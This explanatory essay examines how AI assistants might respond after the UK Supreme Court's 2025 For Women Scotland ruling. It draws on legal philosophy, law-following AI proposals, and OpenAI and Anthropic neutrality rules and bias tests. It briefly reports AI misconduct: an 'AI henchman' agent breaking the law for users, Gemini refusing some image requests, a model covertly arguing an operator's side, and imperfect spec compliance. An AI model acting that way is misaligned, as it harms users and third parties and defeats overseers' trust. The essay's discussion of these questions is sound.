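# How AI assistants should respond when a court ruling abruptly reverses institutional consensus

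## What a court ruling changes and what it leaves as it was

People ask AI assistants about law, policy and morals. The official answers to most of these questions stay the same for years, but occasionally one ruling, rule or decision leads many institutions to change their stated position within days or months. Such a change is an abrupt reversal of institutional consensus, meaning the position that most relevant public bodies, professional associations and large organisations officially hold. Public opinion, scientific evidence and moral argument rarely change that quickly, so an assistant may have to answer when these differ from the institutions' new position. *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers*, the UK Supreme Court's judgment of 16 April 2025 on the meaning of "sex" in British equality law, set off such a reversal.

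### What the court decided

The case depended on how two Acts of Parliament interact. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a trans person can obtain a gender recognition certificate, which makes their acquired gender their gender "for all purposes", except where other legislation provides differently. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on nine grounds, including sex and gender reassignment. Parliament defined a woman in that Act as a "female of any age". It did not state expressly whether "sex" meant biological sex, as the House of Commons Library explains in *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* (2026), so there was room to disagree about what a certificate changes.

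The argument reached the courts through a Scottish law that aims for women to make up half of the non-executive members of public boards. Scottish ministers counted trans women with a certificate towards that half, and For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, challenged them. Many public institutions shared the ministers' view. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which regulates equality law in Great Britain, had advised that a certificate changes a person's sex under the Act, and Lady Haldane, the first judge to hear this challenge, held the same in 2022. In its 2011 code of practice, the commission had gone further and told service providers to generally treat trans people according to the gender in which they present, whether or not they have a certificate. But the consensus was not complete, as the commission had also advised the government before the ruling that a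 biological definition would make the law clearer in eight areas, including sport and hospital wards.

All five justices decided against the ministers. Their holding, meaning the point of law they decided rather than what people take the ruling to mean, is that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. By this they meant a person's sex at birth, which a certificate does not change under the Act. Their reasoning was mostly about keeping the Act coherent. The provisions on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" has its biological meaning, and the justices saw no good reason to give the word a different meaning elsewhere in the Act. The ministers' reading would also have split trans people into two groups with different rights, and service providers could not have told the groups apart because they could not ask who holds a certificate. The case directly concerned few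 people. According to counsel for one of the interveners, 8,464 people had ever obtained a certificate by June 2024, compared with an estimated 96,000 trans people in England and Wales alone.

The justices wrote that it was not their role to "adjudicate on the arguments in the public domain" about the meaning of gender or sex, and they defined "woman" only as Parliament uses the word in this Act. They also made clear that trans people keep their protection against discrimination. An employer still breaks the law if he rejects a trans woman because she is trans or because he perceives her as a woman. The justices did not wish to discourage anyone from appointing trans people to public boards.

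Saying that the law changed on 16 April needs some care, because in legal theory a court declares what a statute has meant all along. The justices wrote that the disputed words "were always intended to mean" biological sex. Browne Jacobson (2025), a law firm advising sports clubs that spring, accepted the theory but added that many organisations had based their policies on the other reading, so the ruling was a significant change for them.

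### How unevenly institutions moved

Some sports bodies acted quickly, while others waited. Sky Sports' *Gender policy in sport* (2025) surveys the rules as they stood on the evening of 2 May, sixteen days after the ruling. The Ultimate Pool Group had reacted first, barring trans women from its female category. The Football Association (FA) had done the same for English women's football from 1 June, affecting about 30 players, and the Scottish FA, the England and Wales Cricket Board and England Netball had announced similar rules. The Football Association of Wales still wanted to see guidance for the sports sector first, and England Boxing saw no immediate consequence for its rules. Matt Porter, chief executive of the Professional Darts Corporation, said that nobody had issued a legal directive and that a trans player could keep competing in its women's series. Athletics, cycling, both codes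 of rugby, tennis and hockey had all decided to restrict their women's categories before the ruling, so anyone following the headlines in May 2025 could easily have credited the court with changes it did not cause.

The bodies that changed their policies had different reasons. The FA said it had always intended to review its policy if there was a material change in the law, in the science or in how the policy worked at the grassroots, and the law had now changed. The cricket board was extending to every level a ban it had applied to the top tiers of the women's game since the start of 2025. The pool group cited a report it had received on whether pool counts in law as a sport in which sex affects performance. None of them was following an instruction from the regulator. The EHRC's *An interim update on the practical implications* (2025), published on 25 April, nine days after the judgment,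 left competitive sport to a later date. Football changed its policy and darts did not, though neither had guidance from the regulator on competitive sport.

The commission wrote in its update that trans women should not use the women's facilities, and trans men should not use the men's, in workplaces and services open to the public, but that trans people should not be left without any facilities. It also wrote that a women-only association of 25 or more members should not admit trans women. Some employers acted almost at once. In the High Court's *Good Law Project Limited v Commissioner for Equality and Human Rights* (2026), Mr Justice Swift described three employees whose employers had relied on the update to tell them which toilets to use, one on 1 May and another on 8 May. The bank Barclays also announced early on that trans women could no longer use the women's toilets in its buildings,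 as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau noted in *Supreme Court ruling on definition of a woman* (2025).

These employers seem to have been exceptions. Redmond (2026), in *Employers Avoid Change 1 Year After Top Court's Sex Ruling*, reported for the legal news service Law360 that few employers had changed their policies on single-sex facilities by April 2026, and put this down to a lack of official guidance. For *Sex-based rights in the City* (2026), Sex Matters, a campaign group that had intervened in the case, sent anonymous enquiries to 15 large financial firms and followed them up with five interviews. HRreview's *Major employers face scrutiny over workplace toilet policies after court ruling* reports that none of the 15 confirmed that it restricted its single-sex facilities by biological sex alone, and that several were waiting for the regulator. This finding agrees with Redmond's, but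 15 firms in one industry are a small sample, and a firm that doesn't confirm a policy to an anonymous enquirer may still have one.

Meanwhile the commission kept changing its guidance. On 24 June 2025 it rewrote its line on workplace toilets to make clear that individual lockable rooms would meet the requirement, but left the web page dated 25 April. Mr Justice Swift called the way it made such changes "opaque" and "very unsatisfactory". On 15 October the commission took the update down, partly to press the responsible minister to approve a permanent code, but the three employers kept their new toilet rules.

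Mr Justice Swift dismissed the legal challenge to the update in February 2026, finding no error of law in it. The commission had written that a women's toilet open to trans women must be open to all men, but he was less certain. He thought there was scope for "a strong argument" the other way where the men's toilets are just as good, since a man sent to them is treated differently but perhaps no worse. He also said the legislation sets only a minimum for the provision of facilities, so an employer who has met it may add other facilities on other terms.

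The permanent code took effect on 5 August 2026, after two consultations, the second of which drew about 50,000 responses. According to the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026), the code does not change the law, though courts must take account of any part of it that seems relevant. It does not cover employers. Lewis Silkin's *The new EHRC Code of Practice for service providers* (2026) describes where the commission disagreed with the High Court. The commission treats a women's service that admits trans women but no other men as "very likely" to be unlawful discrimination. It is more permissive about clubs. An association may define its membership by combining protected groups, and *The Code of Practice for Services, Public Functions and Associations* (2026), by Scottish Trans, gives the example of a craft club open to women and trans people. Any service such a club provides must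 still follow the stricter rules for services.

The Supreme Court's holding stands, but disputes continue over what follows from it. In the week the code took effect, several English councils said they would resist it and campaigners began legal action to make them comply, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Councils resist EHRC single-sex guidance as legal challenges begin*. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal granted the three employees a hearing on whether they may appeal against the February judgment, to take place before the end of the year if practicable, according to *EHRC guidance* (2026) by Good Law Project, a campaign group supporting them. A month later the group announced a second case in *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026). In that case, a Leeds support service for survivors of sexual violence and two trans women argue that the commission has misread the law on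 women's services.

### Five questions that a ruling moves at different speeds

"The court has settled it" can be a claim about the law, what organisations do, what people believe, what the evidence shows or what is right. The aftermath of *For Women Scotland* gives a rough idea of how fast a ruling can change each of these.

A court ruling can change the law immediately, but only on the points it decides. The UK Supreme Court settled the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act on 16 April 2025. The High Court first ruled on what that meaning implies for workplace toilets ten months later, and the claimants are trying to overturn that ruling. An assistant that reasons outward from the Supreme Court's holding will therefore soon move from settled law to interpretation, and the regulator and a High Court judge have already disagreed about one such interpretation.

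How each organisation responds to a ruling can be checked. Some changed their rules within days, others took more than a year, and some had already changed them before the ruling. An observer who counts announcements will overestimate how widespread the change is, because organisations that change their rules announce it, while those waiting for guidance mostly do not issue a statement.

People form beliefs about what a ruling says within hours, and those beliefs can be wrong. Sky Sports pointed out that the court had not "defined a woman", despite many outlets reporting that it had. Beliefs about the ruling are separate from people's own convictions. *Defining moment*, in the political magazine Holyrood, described campaigners celebrating the judgment with a feminist version of Auld Lang Syne and a social media commenter calling it "absolutely insane". Neither reaction looks like a change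 of mind, though only surveys taken before and after a ruling could measure one. A ruling may also shift what people think everyone else believes, which social scientists call the perceived norm. This can differ a good deal from what others actually believe.

A judgment adds nothing to the scientific evidence. Whether trans women keep an athletic advantage after lowering their testosterone is a question for physiologists, and the same studies were available on 17 April as on 15 April. Sports bodies had interpreted those studies differently before the ruling. World Netball called the research it relied on robust when it closed international women's matches to trans players in 2024, while the World Boxing Council said in its policy that there was no consensus on whether a bout between a trans woman and another woman is fair. A ruling can prompt new research, but the results take years.

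A court does not have the authority over moral questions that it has over statutes, though its reasoning may persuade people. A ruling can change what a person ought to do without changing whether the law is a good one, because most people think they have some reason to obey even laws they dislike. The moral disagreement continued through every stage of the case. When the final code appeared, Sex Matters welcomed it in its *Briefing on the draft code of practice* (2026) as a major clarification for services such as rape crisis centres and refuges. A group of UN human rights experts warned that it presents exclusion as a way of complying with the law, according to JURIST's *UN experts warn revised UK Equality Act puts transgender people at risk* (2026).

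### The club secretary

Suppose the secretary of an amateur sports club asks an AI assistant on 16 May 2025, a month after the ruling, "What must our club do?" and "Was the court right?" The club has sixty members, a women's team that plays in a local league, and one changing room for each sex. Its governing body has not announced anything yet.

The first question is partly about practice as well as law. In May 2025, the assistant could have given the court's holding and the commission's interim guidance on changing rooms and women-only associations, and explained that the commission had postponed its guidance on sport. The answer about the team depended largely on the sport's governing body, so a football club and a darts club would have needed different answers. The assistant also needed to address the word "must", because several of the rules then in the news were choices that governing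 bodies had made without a court order. Browne Jacobson advised clubs at the time to review their policies promptly but take the time to get them right, since the commission's full guidance might force early movers to revise their rules again. The advice was reasonable, because the commission reworded its advice on workplace toilets within six weeks, and the 2026 code left room for a mixed membership of women and trans people, an option the secretary could hardly have found in the interim update. The assistant should therefore have dated its answer and said which parts were provisional.

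"Was the court right?" has at least two meanings. The secretary may be asking whether the justices read the statute correctly, which is a question for lawyers. Lady Haldane had read it the other way, but the Supreme Court's reading binds everyone unless Parliament amends the Act or the court itself departs from it. Or the secretary may be asking whether the outcome is fair to the women and the trans people who use the club. No legal authority can answer that question, and it is the one on which an assistant has to decide whether to offer a view.

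### Where an assistant's answer comes from

The model behind an assistant first learns from a very large body of text, which its developer collects up to a date called the training cutoff. The model learns nothing in training about later events. A model with a March 2025 cutoff would have been trained on fourteen years of leaflets, policies and legal commentary based on the commission's 2011 code, but on nothing about the judgment. Even if the cutoff fell some weeks after the ruling, far more of the training text would reflect the old position than the new one. Errors caused by outdated training text are common enough for researchers to measure.

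Many assistants can make up for the gap by retrieval, which means looking up documents while answering, but they still have to judge what kind of text they have found. The secretary's assistant could have found the judgment and the interim update in seconds. It would also have found reports that the court had "defined a woman" and confident pages from campaigners on both sides. From late June it would have found a regulator's page with new wording under an old date.

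Operators' instructions and the developer's training also govern what the assistant does with what it knows. Operators, the businesses that build products on a developer's model, write standing instructions for it. A governing body that runs a help desk for its clubs might instruct the assistant to give the body's own policy and discuss nothing else. The developer, which ranks above the operator, trains the model towards a behaviour specification, a published document on how its models are meant to behave. Such a document can cover whether the model should volunteer opinions on disputed political questions and how it should treat the statements of official bodies. The training does not always succeed, so what a model does has to be checked separately from what it is meant to do. Better retrieval would solve a good part of the problem with the secretary's first question. The specification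 and the operator's instructions matter most for the second question, if it is read as a moral one, because there is no document to look up.

The remaining choice is what the assistant should be built to do. It could follow the institutions and adopt the new official position as its own. It could stay neutral, describing the main views on the disputed question without endorsing any. It could report what changed, when, where, how far the change reaches and who disputes it. Or it could keep to the evidence and change its answer only when the evidence or arguments change, whatever institutions say. It could also handle the secretary's two questions differently.

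Very few authors have written about which of these an assistant should choose after an abrupt reversal. The arguments come instead from the rules that AI developers publish for their models, from legal and political philosophy, and from the practices of teachers, journalists and mapmakers, who often have to decide what to tell people when an official position has just changed.

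## The case for following the new official position

In April 2025, an assistant that followed the new official position would have stopped telling people that a gender recognition certificate changes a person's sex under the Equality Act, and started telling them that it does not. The best case for this approach draws on legal philosophy and on recent proposals for AI systems that obey the law. It is that people need to know the law as it now stands, that courts exist to settle disputes among people who will go on disagreeing, that a private company has no mandate to overrule the courts, and that a public rule makes an assistant's answers predictable.

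### Why defer to a court

A club secretary who relied on the equality commission's 2011 code in May 2025 would have exposed the club to legal claims, however persuasive the old reading of the Act had been. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained why deferring in such a situation can be reasonable. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that a legitimate authority performs a service, because people do better at what they already have reason to do when they let its directives guide them. *The Service Conception* sets out this condition, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. The secretary already has reasons to treat members fairly and to keep the club out of court. If the Supreme Court's reading of the Act serves those reasons better than a private reading would, the court has authority over the secretary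 on that point.

Raz also thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains, that an obligation gives someone both a reason to act and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain competing reasons. Suppose two clubs claim the same pitch for Saturday and let an arbitrator decide. Before the decision, each club can argue about who booked first and who needs the pitch more. Afterwards, the losing club should set those arguments aside and stay away, or the arbitration was pointless. For the same reason, people must be able to find out what an authority has decided without "raising the very same issues which the authority is there to settle". An assistant would raise those issues if it answered a question about current law with its own theory of what Parliament ought to have meant.

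Raz's argument works best where people can agree that the authority is likely to do better than they would. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, begins with people who cannot agree on that or on much else, a situation he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* explains that citizens in this situation feel the need "for a common framework or decision or course of action" but disagree about what it should be. A decision they reach can deserve respect because of how they reached it. In passages quoted in *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2002), Waldron argues that majority voting respects people by giving each person's view equal weight. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) contends that Raz cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others, so his followers may need Waldron's argument too.

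Waldron's view doesn't easily support deferring to judges, though. As Estlund points out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Waldron favors legislatures over supreme courts that sit in judgment on legislation. This is mostly not a problem for *For Women Scotland*, because the justices were interpreting an Act of Parliament, which Parliament can amend. On Waldron's view, Parliament's decision is what deserves respect, and the court's job is to say what that decision was.

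The step about private companies draws on a dispute from early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting worry that AI products carry the values of a small and politically unrepresentative group of employees. It recommends law as the alternative because, in a republic, law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts alignment policies, which companies write with little public scrutiny, with legal rules, which ideally come from open and accountable processes. A developer that had trained its model to keep presenting the old reading of the Equality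 Act as the law would have replaced the Supreme Court's judgment with its own for every user who asked.

Law also has practical advantages as a standard. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people largely agree on where to find it, that legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and that legal systems have procedures for resolving disputes about what the rules mean. A developer can announce that its model states the law as the highest court has declared it, and outsiders can check this, just as they can check a map that takes its place names from an official register. This benefit is limited, however, because the equality commission changed its guidance so often after the ruling that users who knew an assistant would follow the official position could still have had no idea what it would tell them.

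### What the work on AI and law proposes

*Law-Following AI* is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as producing text. Its central proposal is that agents should refuse to break the law even when the people instructing them want them to. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its user.

The proposal is more modest than its title suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in high-stakes settings such as government, and for foundational laws such as core constitutional and criminal law. They are unsure when to require law-following elsewhere. They do not ask for obedience to every law, they would consider letting an agent run some legal risk, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They also leave room for agents to reason about morality. In a footnote on systems that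 only produce text, they accept that a chatbot's output can be unlawful, for example when it defames someone, but they give priority to agents because agents can do more harm. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) again begin their definition with agentic AI in the field's more recent statement, published in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

Kolt and colleagues survey a wider field that they call legal alignment. It covers legal rules as standards for AI behaviour, methods of legal interpretation as a guide to reasoning in new situations, and legal concepts as a model for building trust and cooperation. Some of their standards would go beyond what the law requires. For instance, an AI system marketing a product should avoid fraudulent claims whether or not the law of fraud applies to it. Yet they describe legal alignment as a "critical lower bound" and say that it will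 not solve every problem of AI safety and ethics. The field is also young, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists why AI agents should be law-abiding at all among the questions that motivate the field.

These proposals mainly restrict what an AI system does. A perfectly law-following agent could tell the secretary that the Supreme Court had got it wrong, because saying so breaks no law. The proposals would matter more if the secretary asked an agent to rewrite the club's membership rules and email them to all sixty members, because the new rules might discriminate unlawfully. Nobody in this literature argues that an AI system should think a ruling is correct because a court made it.

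### Conduct and belief

Philosophers usually mark this difference by distinguishing practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, whose judgments give people reasons to believe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004). A legislature that sets a speed limit is a practical authority, and a doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical one. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, a critique of Raz, uses the example of a weather forecaster who warns against a picnic. The forecast changes only what a person should believe about whether the reasons for and against picnics apply today, not the reasons themselves. By contrast, a batter whom the umpire gives out must leave the field, but may go on believing that the ball never touched the bat. Courts resemble umpires in this respect, and the state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy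 notes, is satisfied if people conform, whatever their motives.

The four steps support following the new position on what the user must do much better than on what is true or right. The secretary needs to know the current law to act, but agreeing with the judgment would not make the club any safer. Waldron's argument assumes that people still disagree after the decision, which is why they need a common course of action. A developer whose assistant declines to endorse a ruling is no more overruling the court than a newspaper that criticises a judge. If anything, the point about mandates counts against endorsing rulings, since nobody gave the company a mandate to tell millions of people that a ruling was right. An assistant that always agreed with the highest court would be easy to predict, but that is no reason to think its opinions true.

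When the question is what the law now is, an assistant has to follow the court, because a binding decision largely determines the correct answer. An assistant that kept its own view would be misinforming people.

A defender of following the new position could also argue that a ruling is evidence about the question it decides. Judges hear both sides, read a great deal and publish their reasons, so a person who knows little about a question may do better to trust them than to trust a hunch. Some philosophers even hold that political authorities are theoretical authorities on people's duties, meaning that their directives are evidence of what those duties are. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to questions that the judges considered and are good at answering. In *For Women Scotland* the justices said that it was not their role to decide the public arguments about gender. The argument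 also makes the weight of an official statement depend on the evidence behind it, so a health agency that changes its position, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did on its vaccine page, poses a different problem from a court.

Raz would not have supported wholesale deference. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* records that he denied any general obligation to obey the law, so authority has to be established subject by subject. Even within a subject, it has limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction can override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. The Football Association has authority over who plays in its competitions, and Barclays over the toilets in its buildings. Neither organisation's authority gives an outsider much reason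 to change their mind about sex and gender, even when many such organisations change their rules in one month.

### Dred Scott

In 1857 the US Supreme Court decided *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. Scott, an enslaved man, had sued for his freedom because an owner had taken him to live in Illinois and later the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was banned. Seven of the nine justices ruled that he could not sue, because no person of African descent could be a US citizen. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the majority, also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. An assistant that adopted the new official position as its own belief would have begun telling users that these rulings were correct.

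Senator Stephen Douglas demanded something close to that. He said that anyone who resisted the court's final decision aimed "a deadly blow" at republican government, and his 1858 *Speech at Springfield, Illinois* based the court's authority on Article III of the Constitution. Abraham Lincoln had already replied to him in June 1857, in *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision*. "We offer no resistance to it," Lincoln said, pointing out that nobody had declared Scott free or interfered with his master's legal authority. But he called the decision "erroneous" and promised to do what he could to have the court overrule it. He added that Douglas had applauded President Jackson for disregarding an earlier Supreme Court decision that upheld a national bank.

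Lincoln complied with the Dred Scott ruling while still believing it was wrong, and an assistant could have done the same. A free Black man thinking of suing in federal court in 1857 badly needed to know that the court would turn him away, and the assistant could have told him so without saying that the court would be right.

Dred Scott is a bigger problem for following rulings in conduct than this suggests. A slaveholder who wanted help taking enslaved people into a western territory would have had the court on his side. A defender can reply that no serious theory of authority requires helping him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls law "morally fallible", and philosophers generally agree that any duty to obey it begins only above some threshold of justice. Waldron's argument also gives Taney's ruling little support, because the ruling struck down a compromise that Congress had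 enacted. But somebody has to decide when a law falls below the threshold. For an AI assistant, that would usually be the developer, whose judgment the policy was meant to keep out. A defender's best option is probably to set the threshold so low that only slavery and comparable injustices fall below it, which would leave the developer with few decisions to make.

### Narrow, pending and foreign rulings

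Lincoln said that judicial decisions absolutely settle the case at hand and indicate to the public how courts will decide similar cases later. An assistant that follows a ruling carelessly will treat that indication as already settled, as news outlets did when they reported that the UK Supreme Court had "defined a woman". It can avoid this mistake by following the holding exactly and presenting anything further as a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which agents in doubtful cases act on a prediction of how a court would probably decide. They see limits to this rule, including that some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. Forecasting also requires the assistant to do more than follow the official position. When the equality commission and a High Court judge disagree about women's toilets, for example, it has to weigh their arguments to predict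 how courts will decide.

An appeal complicates conduct less than it might seem to, because procedural law determines what binds people in the meantime. In England an appeal does not by itself suspend a judgment, so the High Court's decision of February 2026 on the commission's update stands while three employees seek permission to appeal against it. If a court does stay a ruling, suspending its effect until the appeal is over, the earlier position usually continues to apply. An assistant can accurately report which position applies on any given day. If its beliefs also had to follow the legal position, they would change with the ruling, change back with the stay and perhaps change again with the appeal court's decision, even if the assistant had encountered no new arguments.

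Lincoln had a stricter test for when a decision deserves lasting acceptance. He looked for a unanimous court, no apparent partisan bias, agreement with legal expectations and the government's past practice, and no reliance on false history. If a decision lacked some of these, he wanted the court to have reaffirmed it over a number of years. *For Women Scotland* was unanimous, but it went against advice the regulator had given for more than a decade. Lincoln's test may be too strict to be very useful, since few if any Supreme Court decisions would pass it, and British courts must apply the 2025 ruling anyway. It does show a risk in following new rulings quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following agent interprets the law, spreading one person's mistakes or unusual legal philosophy everywhere at once. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen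 at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

Courts in different countries can also give conflicting answers. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI system might apply, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. The choice is simple for a local sports club. A club in Liverpool needs an answer based on the Equality Act, and a club in Belfast needs a different one because most of the Act does not apply in Northern Ireland. Both answers can be correct about what a club must do. But an assistant that also based its beliefs on each court's ruling would have to say that the fairness of a women's league depends on whether it plays in Liverpool or Belfast, and few people on either side of the dispute think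 that.

### What the secretary would hear

Following the new official position works well when a club secretary asks, "What must our club do?" In May 2025, the assistant would have given the court's holding and the commission's interim view on changing rooms, and referred the secretary to the sport's governing body about the team. The main risk was treating the commission's view, which it soon revised, as being as authoritative as the court's holding.

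An assistant that follows the new official position will find "Was the court right?" much harder to answer. If the secretary means the legal reasoning, the assistant can truthfully say that the Supreme Court's reading is binding, but that doesn't settle whether it is correct, since a lawyer can apply a judgment while thinking it mistaken. If the secretary means the fairness of the outcome, a strict follower would have to say that the outcome is fair because the court ruled as it did. Neither Raz nor Waldron offers any support for that answer, and the justices expressly declined to give it. The court left no official position on fairness to follow, so the assistant would need some other basis for deciding whether to give an opinion.

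## The case for neutrality on the disputed question

A neutral assistant would answer the club secretary's question about fairness by setting out the main arguments on each side without taking a side. In their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to do roughly this on moral and political disputes. These rules cover controversial topics in general, so applying them in the weeks after a ruling takes some interpretation.

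### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification, treats factual and moral questions differently in its 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so a model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. On topics with several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". A user or a business building on the model can override these defaults with an explicit instruction.

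In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" OpenAI approves two answers. In one, the model says it has no opinions but can present several perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex, explains that proponents see affirmative action as a way to help groups held back by historical inequality while critics see it as a form of discrimination, and asks what the user thinks. But if a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, OpenAI wants it to say no and argue against the policy, and accepts that the user may not know about the instruction.

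American universities had recently gone through an abrupt reversal on this policy. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race, and selective universities across the country had to change their admissions rules. Neither approved answer mentions the ruling. The omission is small, since the answers are short illustrations and the user asked only for a belief. Still, OpenAI lists laws among the context a model should generally give on moral questions, and a user could read either answer without learning that universities can no longer use the policy being debated.

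OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August 2026 edition clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which would help with a user who begins, "Now that the court has defined a woman". A larger revision on 29 October organised the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The 2025 edition already allowed for a user who demands a choice, though in its example the model flips an imaginary coin. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI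 Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. So objectivity is still OpenAI's default, but a secretary who asks outright for the model's own verdict may get one.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets similar aims. Claude, the company's model, should not volunteer political opinions. It should use neutral terms where it can, be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise, and try to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Since early 2024 Anthropic has trained its models towards character traits written in the first person. One such trait is discussing subjects such as abortion and immigration without taking sides, on the ground that it isn't the model's place to influence people's views.

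### Users' own judgement and the assistant's reach

Both companies defend these rules mainly as a way of respecting users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented objectivity in February 2025 as a way of helping people make their own best decisions, and the October edition describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy. Anthropic argues that a model which makes a more persuasive case for one side fails to help users form their own judgements. The secretary, for example, will have to defend the club's decision, whatever it is, to sixty members, some of them angry, and will probably manage this better by understanding both arguments than by relying on a chatbot's verdict.

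The number of people who use one assistant gives developers another reason for restraint. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models interact with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a million people asked about a ruling in the week after it, and the assistant's opinion changed the minds of one in a hundred. Ten thousand people would have shifted the same way because of one company's choice, and none of them could have seen that the others had heard the same thing. A thousand columnists with the same combined influence would have pushed in many directions, and their readers could have switched newspapers. The danger is probably greatest just after a ruling, when many people are undecided and asking much the same question.

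OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence would not remove the problem, because models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. OpenAI also worries that training models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society would mean the company was "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is about obedience, but a company whose model told everyone whether a ruling was fair would be adjudicating morality at least as broadly.

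Neutrality also works well when institutions reverse their positions. The *For Women Scotland* judgment added little to the arguments about fairness, so an assistant's summary of them would hardly have needed to change. A developer with an established practice of neutrality can also cite it when a minister wants its model to endorse a ruling or a campaign group wants it to condemn one. OpenAI has committed to never deliberately compromising objectivity through its own standing instructions in ChatGPT. This commitment does not cover businesses that build on its models, so a sports governing body could still instruct its help-desk assistant to defend its new policy.

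The argument from respect is weaker when a user sincerely asks for an opinion. Someone who asks a knowledgeable friend "What do you think?" and gets a survey of the literature may reasonably feel patronised. OpenAI partly addresses this complaint by permitting its models to take a side on request. But the argument from reach still applies, because giving ten thousand people the same opinion moves them in the same direction even if they all asked for it. A developer that takes reach seriously therefore has a reason to keep its model neutral, although this will annoy some users.

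### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic has tried to measure whether models behave this way. Its Paired Prompts method gives a model two requests on the same contested topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican perspectives on healthcare. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two responses. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores low on even-handedness. The grader also records how often the model acknowledges opposing views and refuses to help.

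Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. On even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. Anthropic regards these four as similar. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower, and the highest was Opus 4.1's 46%. This is unsurprising because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

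Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its models, which would be a serious weakness if other graders disagreed. When GPT-5 did the grading, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A more worrying problem is that the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no such instructions, which may partly explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

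These models are now more than a year old. In 2026 OpenAI published a broader test of how well its own models comply with the Model Spec. It reported overall compliance rates of 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover the whole document, including personality and tone, so they show only in general that models do not always follow a specification.

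Neither test was built for reversals. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on current US politics and did not "anticipate future changes in political debates". Adding new topics would fix only part of this, because the test's designers decide that a question has two sides before the method checks whether a model treats them alike. A model could get full marks for two equally good essays about the Equality Act that both rely on the law as most institutions understood it before April 2025. The grader also checks whether the evidence in the two responses is similarly strong, so a model might lose marks for accurately giving weaker evidence for the weaker side.

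### False balance

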